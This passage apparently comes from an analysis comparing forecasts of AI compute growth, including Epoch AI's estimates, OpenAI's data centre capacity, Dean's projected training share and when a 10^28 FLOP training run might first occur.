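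The stock has grown faster than that so far, by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 by Epoch AI's estimate, although slower chip sales should bring the rate down. Leading developers are roughly on Dean's path. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, and computing power would grow faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

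None of this tests a forecast of the largest training run. Dean also expected the share of compute going to training to fall from 40% in 2026 to 20% by the end of 2027. With total compute growing 3.4-fold a year, all training compute would grow only 2.4-fold a year between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. The largest run could keep growing 5-fold a year only by taking a rapidly rising share of training compute.

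These forecasts differ in what they predict for 2027. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from Grok 4 would bring the training compute record to 10²⁸ FLOP between May and September of that year. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the end of 2027 includes no models that large. Epoch AI expects the first one in 2027 in its aggressive scenario, 2028 in its median scenario and 2029 in its conservative one. Checking these forecasts will require compute figures for the largest closed models.
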